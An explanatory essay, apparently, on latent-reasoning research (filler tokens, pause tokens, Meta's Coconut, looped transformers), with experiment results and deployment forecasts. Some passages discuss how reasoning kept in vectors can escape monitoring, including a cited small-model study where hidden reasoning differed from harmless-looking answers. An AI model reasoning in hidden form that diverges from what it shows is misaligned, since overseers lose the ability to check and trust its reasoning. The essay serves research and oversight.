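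Filler tokens can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't work on the problem while reading them. In one experiment on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The improvement remained, so in this case it can't have come from calculations about the question at those positions.

Brauer and colleagues have better evidence of real calculation, from looking inside two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. They then examined the models' internal vectors during questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum tended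 to appear in the last layers, just before the answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

They also replaced the stored vectors at the dots with those from a different system of equations. The answer to that system rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model uses what it stores there. The intermediate values formed in the same order as they do without filler, from lower layers to higher ones, as expected if dots spread the work over more positions without making it deeper.

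Encouragingly for overseers, an automated method in the experiment recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases by reading only the vectors and having another language model interpret the result. However, Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name, and outsiders cannot apply the method to closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

### An ability that nobody adopted

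Researchers added filler dots or numbers to the prompts of models that were already available, and some of the models benefited. These results did not require a laboratory to adopt the technique by deciding to build or train a model that uses it.

Outsiders can't check how Google or Anthropic trained their models, so one of them could have trained for this skill on purpose. But it seems more likely to me that the skill is a by-product of general training than that four companies (Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi) separately chose to train something so obscure and said nothing about it.

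 The gains are also patchy across models and tasks, which fits a by-product better than a goal.

Deliberate training has so far worked less well. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and let it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits, but the filler gave it no lasting advantage at test time. Supervised fine-tuning also failed. By contrast, Brauer and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, given only a few examples and an instruction not to reason in words, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. They also report that, in those attempts, counting raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

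Anyone who forecasts products from papers by counting adopted techniques would miss filler tokens, even though some deployed models can now do what worried Pfau and colleagues. Their paper warned of the ability about a year and a half before Greenblatt reported it, but it arrived without an announcement or a change of architecture. Researchers found it by testing models after release, which is also how they measure no-CoT time horizons (the length of task a model can complete without writing any reasoning). The ability is still modest, and Baherwani and colleagues note that filler helps much less than a written chain of thought on the same problems.

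### Why pause tokens may have stayed in the laboratory

Pause tokens can't come into use by accident in this way, because a model has to be trained to use the new token. In October 2025, two years after the first paper, *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) described a Google DeepMind method that lets a model request more time by producing a "don't know" token. The paper, which shares an author with the first, tested the method on Google's open Gemma models. This shows that Google is still interested in the technique, but not that it plans to sell it.

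Galashov and colleagues' results also weaken the argument that pauses have to be introduced in pretraining. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three ordinary pauses after every token and 10.13 with their new method. They think fine-tuning worked for them, and not for Goyal's group, partly because they put pauses after every token instead of scattering a few at random. The pauses take up context, however. With three per token, 2,048 tokens of text fill a context of 8,192.

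Companies haven't visibly adopted pause tokens, probably mostly because the gains are small and a better alternative exists. Pause training added one point on GSM8K, while a chain-of-thought prompt had already added 39 points for PaLM, a far larger model, without any extra training. Since o1, companies have had a proven way to turn extra computation into better reasoning, and it adds serial depth, which pauses don't. For quick answers without reasoning, repeating the prompt is an alternative that needs no training.

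Secrecy is harder to rule out, because pauses can help during training without being needed afterwards. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) inserted pause tokens between reasoning steps during fine-tuning, but didn't train the model to predict them. Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters averaged 1.7 to 6.3 points higher on five maths tests than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the model losing less of what it already knew, which doesn't depend on pauses being present when it answers. A company could train this way and release a model that looks ordinary, but that wouldn't count as deployment here, because the released model never pauses.

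Baherwani and colleagues expect commercial interest in hidden computation to grow. Processing tokens supplied in advance can be cheaper than generating new ones, and a rival can't copy reasoning that never appears in the output. Companies with these motives could use tokens that carry information instead of empty ones. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, trains abstract tokens to serve as a reasoning trace.

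Another option is to feed the model's own vectors back into it. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compared this with pause tokens in four-layer models that had to follow chains of linked statements. Both kinds of model did well on chains of 3 to 6 links, the lengths they had trained on, but the models that fed vectors back were clearly more accurate on chains of 7 to 12 links. The pause-token model had relied heavily on a shortcut, using the number of statements that pointed to each possible answer. The ranking is weak evidence about commercial systems, because the models were tiny, the task was artificial, and the model trained to write a chain of thought did worst on the longer chains.

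## Coconut, Meta's continuous-thought model

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is the best-known method for feeding a model's own vectors back into it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and UC San Diego introduced it in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Two years later, researchers still compare new methods with Coconut, but no deployed model is publicly known to reason in continuous thoughts.

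Hao and colleagues argued that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet a model uses almost the same amount of computation for each. They therefore wanted a model that could reason without words and use language only when necessary.

### How it works

Hao and colleagues describe an ordinary language model in two lines:

H_t = Transformer(E_t)

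next-token probabilities = softmax(W h_t)

Here E_t is the list of input vectors up to position t, one for each token, and H_t is the list of vectors the last layer outputs. The last vector in H_t, written h_t, is called the last hidden state. The matrix W turns h_t into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Coconut adds a "latent mode" in which the model skips the second line. One special token opens this mode and another closes it. If the opening marker is at position i, the input at a later position t inside the latent mode is

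E_t = [e(x₁), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, …, h_{t−1}],

where e(x) is the usual input vector for token x. From the marker onwards, the model's own output vectors take the place of words.

Suppose a question and the opening marker fill positions 1 to 21, and the model gets three continuous thoughts. The vector h₂₁ becomes the input at position 22, h₂₂ the input at 23, and h₂₃ the input at 24. The closing marker is at position 25, and the model then writes its answer in words. The model generates no tokens for positions 22 to 24, so those positions contain no text to read.

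The researchers usually fixed the number of thoughts in advance. They also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, which worked about as well.

### Replacing written steps one at a time

Nobody can write down the correct vectors for a maths problem, so the model can't learn them from examples as it learns words. Hao and colleagues instead began training with written reasoning and removed it in stages. They adapted this from iCoT, an earlier method that gradually deletes the written steps until the model answers directly.

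In one problem from the paper's data, a man cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the task is to work out what he pays in a year. The table shows how the training text for this problem changes when two vectors replace each written step, as in the paper's maths experiments.

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
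| 1 | 2 vectors; 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 vectors; 12 ÷ 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 vectors; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| Final | 6 vectors; answer 300 |

At each stage, training reduces the quantity

L = −log P(remaining steps and answer | question, thoughts),

which is small when the model gives the correct remaining text a high probability. The vectors themselves get no grade. They don't have to encode the deleted steps, and only have to help the model predict what comes next. Training can still improve them, because it can calculate how a small change in each vector would affect the error in the later text.

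### What the experiments found

In their main experiments, Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They tested it on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems that also appeared in the chain-of-thought papers, and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented words. In ProntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules. ProsQA, which they created for this paper, contains questions such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Its rules form a network of about 23 concepts with many dead ends, and the shortest route to the answer takes about four steps.

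The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens or thoughts generated in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Direct answer | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| iCoT | 30.0 (2.2) | 99.8 (3.0) | 98.2 (8.2) |
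| Pause tokens | 16.4 (2.2) | 77.7 (3.0) | 75.9 (8.2) |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Coconut's stages, with no thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |

Coconut was much more accurate than written reasoning on ProsQA and about equally accurate on ProntoQA, but it scored almost nine points lower on GSM8K, the arithmetic test. It was faster on all three, taking 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem compared with 0.26 for written reasoning, and 0.11 seconds per ProntoQA puzzle compared with 0.85.

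The lower rows matter more for judging the method. On both logic tests, where Coconut got its best results, a model trained through the same stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well, and iCoT did slightly better than Coconut on ProsQA. The gain on these tests seems to come from gradually removing the written steps. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 12.5 points over the same training without them and 10 points over pause tokens, but Coconut still scored lower than a model that reasoned in ordinary text.

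Adding more continuous thoughts didn't close the gap. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of vectors per written step from zero to two, but with three it fell slightly and varied more between runs because training became unstable. In an extension of this test in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut solved 32.65% of the problems with 6 thoughts and the same share with 21, while its speedup over written reasoning fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times.

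The amount of hidden computation was also small. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so six continuous thoughts, which require seven passes in a row, make a hidden chain of 84 layers. GPT-3 goes through 96 in a single forward pass. A long series of thoughts could far exceed that, but the experiments didn't use one.

### The search interpretation

The paper claims that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought has to choose one. If a vector can represent all the options, the model can explore them side by side and drop the bad ones later, a pattern known as breadth-first search.

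Hao and colleagues tested whether the model kept several options open by interrupting its latent reasoning after one or two thoughts and making it continue in words. In one ProsQA puzzle with four possible first steps, the model gave the most likely step a probability of only 33% after one thought. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to a concept reached through a different first step. Committing to the most likely first step would have led down the wrong branch. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second. The model also judged concepts near the end of a path more reliably than those far from it, which would explain why delaying the choice helps.

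Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, then proved that a transformer can work this way. They studied the problem of finding which of two nodes in a network can be reached from a starting node. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V_c| is their number and u_v is the vector for node v. For example, let the start r lead to a and b, let a lead to c, and let b lead to d and e. After one step the thought is (u_r + u_a + u_b)/√3. After two steps it is the sum of all six node vectors divided by √6. If the question is whether r leads to d or to some unconnected node z, the model compares the thought with both. The overlap with d is 1/√6, about 0.41, and the overlap with z is 0.

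A two-layer transformer can solve any such problem with D continuous thoughts, where D is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. When a transformer with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing, the best published method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. But Zhu, Hao and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning can't do better, and they leave such a proof to future work.

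Researchers trained a two-layer model from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. Using continuous thoughts, it answered nearly every question correctly. With a written chain of thought, a two-layer model got about 75% right and a 12-layer model got 83%. In the first continuous thought, the model's attention to links it could reach from its starting point was about 50 times as strong as its attention to links it couldn't.

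The proof gives every token in the vocabulary its own independent direction, so the internal vector must contain more numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Commercial models don't meet this condition, because they have far more tokens than numbers in their vectors. Slightly overlapping directions may be enough for them, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Whether the thoughts do the work

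If the vectors carry out a search, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested this in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), using GPT-2 and three slightly newer models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on ProsQA with Coconut's training stages. Removing all the vectors reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%.

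They also tracked which concept the vectors pointed to most strongly. In a model with a written chain of thought, the correct next step was strongest at first and the final answer was strongest at the end, as one would expect if the model were working through the problem. In Coconut, the final answer was strongest from the start. The model seemed to find the answer in a single forward pass and then copy it from one thought to the next.

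Models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its vectors did represent several options at once. This largely reconciles the critique with the results of Zhu, Hao and colleagues, who also trained their models from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary language training teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers, which collapses the mixture of options. They also found that wider vectors helped these small models more than extra layers did, as expected from the theory.

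Commercial models begin with ordinary language training, so the result for adapted models is more relevant to them. A company that wanted its model to search in parallel might have to introduce continuous thoughts during pretraining, as Goyal and colleagues concluded for pause tokens.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had already reached a harsher conclusion in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They first reproduced the GPT-2 results to within a point. Then they trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped the reasoning between questions, so that each model answered one question with its reasoning about another. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the swap.

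| Model | Written chain of thought | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 39.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.4 → 71.0 |

The wrong written reasoning misled the models badly, but the wrong vectors hardly affected them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and called the method a "pseudo-reasoning mechanism".

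This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. It trained the models' continuous thoughts on ProntoQA's logic puzzles but tested them on general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer without reasoning. Vectors trained to track invented concepts would be little help with a history question.

The second experiment used Coconut to train Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was C 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on ordinary data. This shows that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same skewed questions with written reasoning, so it doesn't show that Coconut is more prone to shortcuts than written reasoning.

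ProsQA contains such shortcuts. Its puzzle generator gives the correct answer fewer incoming links than the wrong one, on average, which is why the link-counting that Cheng and Zhang saw in their pause-token model works. Their model with a written chain of thought relied on a similar cue, but the models with continuous thoughts were much less affected.

Cheng and Zhang also have some of the best evidence that continuous thoughts can do part of the reasoning. They made pairs of puzzles that differed only in two swapped links, which reversed the correct answer, and moved a thought from one puzzle into the other. This often changed the answer to match the puzzle the thought came from, if the model could see only its thoughts when answering. Links swapped near the start of the path took effect in early thoughts, and links swapped further along took effect only in later thoughts, as in a step-by-step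 search. The pattern was less clear when the model could also look back at the question.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against relying on patterns alone. It compared Coconut and a successor, CODI, with models that lacked the vector feedback or the staged training. Those models showed the same search-like patterns and readable intermediate sums, which did not always affect the answer. This undercuts Hao and colleagues' main evidence for a search, the probabilities they read after each thought. The paper also found that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, which fits the conflicting results better than saying that they either use them or don't. Similarly, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) attributes a latent-reasoning model's chess performance more to its weights than to its thoughts.

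### Larger models and longer problems

A technique for commercial use has to work on large models, but Coconut's advantage over answering directly shrank as models grew. The current version of Hao and colleagues' paper, updated in August 2026, includes tests on two of Meta's Llama models. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 26.0% to 31.7% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 42.2% to 43.6%, whereas they had doubled GPT-2's score. The Llama models got only one thought per written step and less training than GPT-2, which may account for part of the difference. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models find it harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much training on language. They expect that consistently beating written reasoning will take a lot of research on pretraining in latent space.

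Successors to Coconut improved on it but still scored below written chain of thought. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, the best of them scored about 54%, compared with 45% for Coconut and 62% for written chain of thought. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) reports these figures and argues that even the remaining gap is misleadingly small. Researchers usually train on about 385,000 artificial problems whose solutions are bare equations about 25 tokens long. More than half of these problems reduce to 100 patterns.

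They therefore moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and used solutions the models had written themselves. These averaged about 350 tokens for the Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Base model | Written chain of thought | CODI, best version | Yerram and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

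Continuous thoughts kept only about a third of the accuracy of written reasoning. This is probably the most important result for forecasting products. The models were small, but 350 tokens is short compared with the thousands that commercial reasoning models may write.

One likely reason is that errors build up along the chain, a risk that Nye and colleagues raised in 2021. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off in Coconut, where a vector can keep several paths open but noise accumulates from step to step. This may not matter for a four-step puzzle, but in a long calculation one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong.

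Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report the best result so far for a larger model. They say earlier latent methods did worse than written reasoning above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models grew. Their method, LOTUS, came within one point of a written chain of thought on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reasoned 2.5 times as fast. It did this by filling a block of positions and running the whole model over them several times, rather than producing thoughts one after another, which is Coconut's central idea. This makes LOTUS a form of recurrent depth, the main rival approach.

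### The obstacles to a product

When a model learns from written reasoning, it can process the whole solution in one forward pass because every token is known in advance. Coconut has to compute each continuous thought before it can start the next, so training with n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes in sequence. Six thoughts take seven passes, and a chain of 10,000 tokens compressed tenfold into 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001. Storing intermediate results avoids repeated work, but the passes must still run one after another.

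Researchers have since eased this problem considerably. Yerram and colleagues' method, C-MTP, cuts the written solution into groups of a few tokens and defines each thought as the average of their input vectors:

z = (1/s) Σ e(token), summed over the s tokens in the group.

Because the text is known, all the thoughts are known too, and a single pass is enough. A training step took about half as long as with CODI. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* also avoids the sequential passes by training on known intermediate steps, and LOTUS needs only a fixed number of loops.

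Coconut's training depends on the written reasoning that the method is meant to replace. Training starts with this text and removes it in stages. Without those stages, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, below the 16.5% of a model that answered directly. The need for written reasoning is less of an obstacle for companies than it was in 2024, because reasoning models can now produce it in bulk. C-MTP and LOTUS also depend on it. Cheng and Zhang did without it, but only in four-layer models on artificial puzzles.

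The difficulty of using reinforcement learning with Coconut was probably the most serious commercial obstacle, because reinforcement learning is what made written reasoning so successful. The group comparison used to train DeepSeek-R1 works only if the attempts differ, and they differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Coconut picks nothing at random during its thoughts, so it produces the same vectors every time it gets the same question. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

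Several methods now get around this. CoLaR, which Yerram and colleagues tested, predicts an average and a spread for each thought and draws a vector at random from that distribution. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) adds special latent tokens to the vocabulary, so that the model can choose among them as it would among words, and then applies reinforcement learning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also cite a method by Butt and others that trains continuous thoughts directly with reinforcement learning and does about as well as written reasoning on standard maths tests. That is an advance on Coconut, but companies have little reason to switch to a method that only equals written reasoning in accuracy unless it also makes the model cheaper to run.

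The remaining problem is accuracy on long, realistic reasoning, where published results are still poor. Several of the fixes also make some of the reasoning readable again. C-MTP picks actual tokens before averaging them, and Yerram and colleagues could read those tokens well enough to see the model dropping minus signs and making arithmetic errors. Fan and colleagues recovered most of the written steps from LOTUS's vectors because they trained the vectors to match those steps. A product based on either method might be easier to monitor than the word "neuralese" suggests, at least until further training weakened the link between the vectors and the text.

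### What Meta did next

Meta's researchers released Coconut's code and continued to study it, mostly with academic partners. *Reasoning by Superposition* appeared in May 2025. Of its six authors, only Yuandong Tian, the last author of the original Coconut paper, had a Meta affiliation. Shibo Hao, the first author of the original, had done that work at Meta but was now listed only under UC San Diego. A second paper that year analysed how the mixture of search paths arises during training. Both papers were about why Coconut works on small networks of concepts. Neither tried to build a larger or more practical model, though one would expect such work if Meta were preparing a product in public.

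Tian, the person who connected the original paper to its follow-ups, left Meta in October 2025, when the company cut several hundred jobs in its AI division. This doesn't mean the research ended, and the paper's 2026 revision shows that someone was still maintaining it.

No developer is known to have used continuous thoughts in a released model, including Meta in its 2026 Muse models. The research versions have stayed small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (October 2026) still compared its own method with Coconut and other research methods.

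Coconut is therefore a censored case, meaning that its lag between publication and deployment is known only to exceed the 24 months since the paper appeared. That isn't long enough to call it a failure, since STaR had no product after two years either. But OpenAI was by then privately confident in its method, and no public evidence suggests that any company is as confident in continuous thoughts.

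### Coconut as a warning

People concerned with AI safety took the paper seriously early on. Examples include Korbak and colleagues' statement and the scenario *AI 2027*, which used the paper to illustrate how future models might think in vectors. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) noted that the Coconut paper had no safety evaluation. Ramjee also showed in a small model that hidden reasoning can differ from harmless-looking answers, though simple classifiers could often detect this in the vectors.

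Most of the people who discounted Coconut were researchers who had tested it. Zhang and colleagues doubted that it reasons in its vectors at all, and Yerram and colleagues thought easy tests had made it look more practical than it was. These criticisms are about Coconut as it exists, while the safety writers were mainly worried about what a better version would do, so both can be right. Only the criticisms help predict when latent reasoning might appear in a product.

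A careful reader could have seen much of this in the Coconut paper in December 2024. Its results table showed that written reasoning did better than Coconut on arithmetic, and that nearly all of Coconut's gain on logic puzzles remained when the continuous thoughts were removed. These results were a reason to expect a long wait before deployed models used latent reasoning, even for someone who agreed that the idea was dangerous.

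## Recurrent-depth models in published research

Recurrent depth, the repetition of a block of layers before each token, predates chain-of-thought prompting by more than three years. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, DeepMind and Google Brain published an early transformer with recurrent depth in July 2018. It was rare in large language models until 2025, when university groups, Google and ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) tested it in models of up to a few billion parameters. In July 2026 it appeared in an open-weight model meant for general use, two months before the first reports that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra.

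Recurrent depth is easier to train at scale than Coconut's continuous thoughts because a looped model can learn from ordinary text, without written solutions to imitate, and the number of loops doesn't increase with the length of the text.

### From the Universal Transformer to 2025

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) addressed a weakness of ordinary transformers, which often failed at simple tasks, such as copying a string of symbols, when the examples were longer than those in training. Recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one item at a time and updates a running state, handled such tasks easily but were slow to train. The Universal Transformer processes all positions at once, as an ordinary transformer does, but applies the same transformation to them repeatedly. It did better than standard transformers on a wide range of algorithmic and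 language tasks, and raised the English-to-German translation score by 0.9 points on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality.

Developers of large language models nevertheless went on adding layers instead of repeating them. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, give the main reason: a looped model predicts text less accurately than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. A company that could add more layers therefore had little reason to reuse the ones it had. This changed once o1 showed how much a model could gain from extra computation when answering, since loops offered another way to use that computation.

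### The design of Geiping and colleagues

The paper that restarted the subject came out in February 2025. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided a transformer into three parts. A few opening layers, P, turn the text into vectors. A core block, R, then runs r times, and a few closing layers, C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

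e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text so far, e is the output of the opening layers, sᵢ is the model's internal state after i loops and p is the list of probabilities. At the start of each loop, a small extra layer merges e with the current state.

The core receives e in every loop because a method that improves a guess step by step needs the data at each step. For example, one can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess g and repeatedly replacing it with the average of g and 2/g. A first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Each step applies the same operation and uses the number 2, and any positive first guess leads to the same answer. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues started from random noise because they wanted the model to settle on a result that didn't depend on where it began.

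The researchers also varied the number of loops during training, drawing it at random from a distribution with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average, but a few were much higher. This taught the core to work at many depths, so users could choose the number of loops after training.

Training through so many loops would normally take a great deal of memory. Backpropagation, the procedure used to adjust a network's weights, works backwards through the calculation and requires storing the intermediate results of every step it covers. Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last 8 loops, so memory use did not grow with r. The opening layers still received a training signal because their output enters every loop.

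The shortcut also saves computation. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) count about 6 operations per parameter per token for a loop that runs forwards and backwards, and 2 for one that runs only forwards. By that count, 32 full loops take 6 × 32 = 192 operations per token for each parameter in the core. The shortened version runs 8 loops in both directions and 24 only forwards, which takes 6 × 8 + 2 × 24 = 96 operations, half as many.

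A looped model's effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus the number of repeated layers times the number of loops, which *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) writes as L_fixed + T × L_loop. Geiping and colleagues' large model has two opening layers, four core layers that repeat and two closing layers.

| Loops | Calculation | Effective depth |
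|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 4 × 1 + 2 | 8 layers |
| 32 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 | 132 layers |
| 64 | 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 | 260 layers |

With 32 loops, a model with eight real layers is deeper than GPT-3, which has 96.

### What the 3.5-billion-parameter model could do

The model has about 1.5 billion parameters in the opening and closing layers, 1.5 billion in the core and 0.5 billion in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Geiping and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens, much of it code and mathematics, on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They had enough computing time for only one large run.

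The NeurIPS version of Geiping and colleagues' paper gives the percentage of correct answers for different numbers of loops.

| Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
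| MMLU (general knowledge) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

On GSM8K, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how answers were marked. Nearly all of the gain came in the first 16 loops. The model wrote a chain of thought in that test, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. Geiping and colleagues also describe looping as compatible with written reasoning.

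To measure how much the loops contributed, the researchers trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data up to 180 billion tokens. At that point, the looped model solved about 10% of GSM8K problems and the ordinary one about 2%. This shows that loops can make a small model better, but not that they are a good use of computing power, because the looped model did many times as much computation per token.

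A fairer comparison is with an early version of OLMo 2 32B, an ordinary open model that had also been trained on 800 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their model took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer.

| Test | Looped, 3.5B parameters | OLMo 2, 32B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.2 | 17.7 |
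| HellaSwag | 65.2 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 31.4 | 59.5 |

The looped model did better at mathematics and programming but far worse on general knowledge. Its training data favoured the first two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

### Google's work on loops as reasoning steps

Saunshi and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, tested the same division between reasoning and knowledge under more controlled conditions. One task was to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A 12-layer transformer scored 100% and a one-layer transformer scored 0%. One that ran its single layer 12 times scored 99.6% with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's parameters, which shows that this task required depth but very few distinct weights.

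The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The table shows its results beside those of smaller models, some of them looped to do the same amount of computation. The "reasoning primitives" are short artificial tasks that test reasoning without requiring stored facts. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

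| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

A laboratory that judged looped models by perplexity alone would have rejected them all. Running 12 layers twice closed about a third of the perplexity gap between 12 and 24 layers, but the looped model beat the 24-layer one on maths and on the reasoning primitives. The four-layer model run six times had the best score on the primitives but remembered few facts.

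Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops. A model that writes a chain of thought already runs in a loop, adding one token per pass. A looped model can instead carry the intermediate result in its vectors and update those at many positions in each loop.

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may not find them. It also requires one loop for each step of reasoning. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so matching them this way would take thousands of loops, but most published looped models use two to eight.

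The paper gave mixed evidence for forecasting Google's products. It showed that a company with a leading commercial model was interested in loops, but it also proposed a way to do without them, by training an ordinary model, which never repeats a layer, so that its layers become similar to each other. This kept much of looping's benefit for reasoning without harming perplexity.

A second Google paper, *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), followed in July 2025, written by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, the Mila institute in Montreal, Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud. Their models, based on ordinary ones of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, include a small router that decides how many loops each token gets. With a maximum of three, for example, all tokens might go through the first loop, two thirds through the second and one third through the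 third. This averages two loops per token and saves computation on easy words. Bae and colleagues report lower perplexity than ordinary models for the same training computation, whereas looping every token equally had made perplexity slightly worse. They describe the design as a way to build latent reasoning into pretraining.

### ByteDance's Ouro

In October 2025, ByteDance's Seed laboratory and its academic partners published *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025). The paper describes two models, called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Geiping and colleagues had used. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run the whole stack of layers four times, which gives effective depths of 96 and 192 layers.

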